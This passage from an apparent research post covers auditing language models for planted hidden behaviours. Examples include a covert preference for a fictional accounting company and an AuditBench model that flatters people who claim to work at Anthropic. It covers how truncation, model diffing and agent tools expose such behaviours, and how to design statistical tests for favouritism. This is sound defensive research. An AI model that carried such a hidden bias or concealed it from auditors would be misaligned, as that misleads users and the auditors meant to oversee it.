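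GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses. It succeeded for 85–98% of the models trained on documents but only 18–38% of those trained on conversations. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models had confessed in 59% of tests and the conversation-trained models in 10.5%, so truncation may restore a confession that the documents had made possible. The Tallowby conversations never describe the preference, so they resemble the conversation training. AuditBench is also a favourable setting, as the post acknowledges, because each model has only one hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 biases, a single direction revealed none of them, and after a full post-training run the strongest direction would probably reflect something else.

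*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, pairs truncation with adversarial decoding, which amplifies logit differences to expose tokens normally too improbable to be sampled. Adversarial decoding matched truncation's performance, and it can replace the original model with a reference prompted to behave safely. That replacement seems less promising for Tallowby, since a safety instruction contains no reason to recommend a different accounting package.

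*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests whether singular values can be used to tell harmful fine-tunes from benign ones. The score is the chance that a random harmful fine-tune ranks above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The singular-value features scored between 0.57 and 0.66 in four settings, and 0.46 on backdoors. They were a weak guide to whether a fine-tune was harmful, and an auditor would still have to identify what was wrong with it.

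### Why a name is ambiguous

Ordinary training also makes names more likely, as the neutral control for the Musk model showed, so an auditor who looks for names as a sign of favouritism may find some that are unrelated to it. Post-training teaches an assistant who made it, so the developer's name should become more likely in all sorts of text. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, the planted difference was a rule about British spelling, but the agent reported that one model acknowledged being Gemini while the other called itself only a large language model trained by Google. In AuditBench, every model plays "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", so "Nexus" might well rank high in the readout of a model whose hidden behaviour concerns animal welfare.

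Some names have even less to do with favouritism. Google DeepMind compared two versions of Gemini Flash and found that the newer one repeatedly named the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". A readout could rank that name near the top, and an auditor who didn't know it was fictional might spend a day trying to identify the person.

Evidence can also point to the right kind of favouritism without naming who benefits. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. After truncation, it described a tendency to agree too readily with users who claim certain professional affiliations, but did not name Anthropic. It also suggested testing this tendency with different personas.

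The AuditBench agent did find the beneficiary in another way. It used a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This alone showed only that such people were common in the training data. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies and found the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An agent that could only chat rarely found the behaviour, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped.

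### Testing for favour

For Tallowby, the auditor could start by asking both models the same 100 open questions about which accounting package to buy. If Tallowby comes first in 60 of the suspect's answers and 25 of the reference model's, the gap is 35 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} \approx 0.065$$

so the gap is more than five standard errors. An auditor who required a gap of three would catch a preference this strong about 99% of the time, and chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 700 comparisons. Checking all eleven flags from the first example in this way would take 2,200 replies, which is cheap.

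A real gap could still have an innocent cause. The suspect may have learned from recent documents that Tallowby cut its prices, which should make it recommend Tallowby more often. The next test should therefore supply all the facts. The auditor describes two packages, asks which one suits a bakery with six employees, then swaps the names and asks again. Half of the questions should list the packages in the opposite order, since models can favour whichever option comes first. The suspect favours the company if its recommendation follows the name more than the reference model's does, but has only learned about Tallowby if its recommendation follows the description.

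The Tallowby tilt also affects what the model leaves out, so an auditor could add a third set of questions that describe the same price rise at both companies and ask for a summary. A model that mentions only the rival's increase is biased even if it recommends neither product.

The auditor can start without a company name. If the readout contains only "invoice" and "ledger", replies to the open questions will still include company names, and the auditor can check which company gained the most. If the readout doesn't even suggest a subject, the auditor could run the same search across 200 kinds of product with 30 companies each, using 40,000 replies. With 6,000 comparisons and a threshold of three standard errors, about eight companies would pass by chance. A threshold of four would reduce this to roughly one false result in every five audits and would still catch Tallowby about nine times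 in ten. No threshold would exclude companies that the model really had come to favour through ordinary post-training, perhaps including its own developer.
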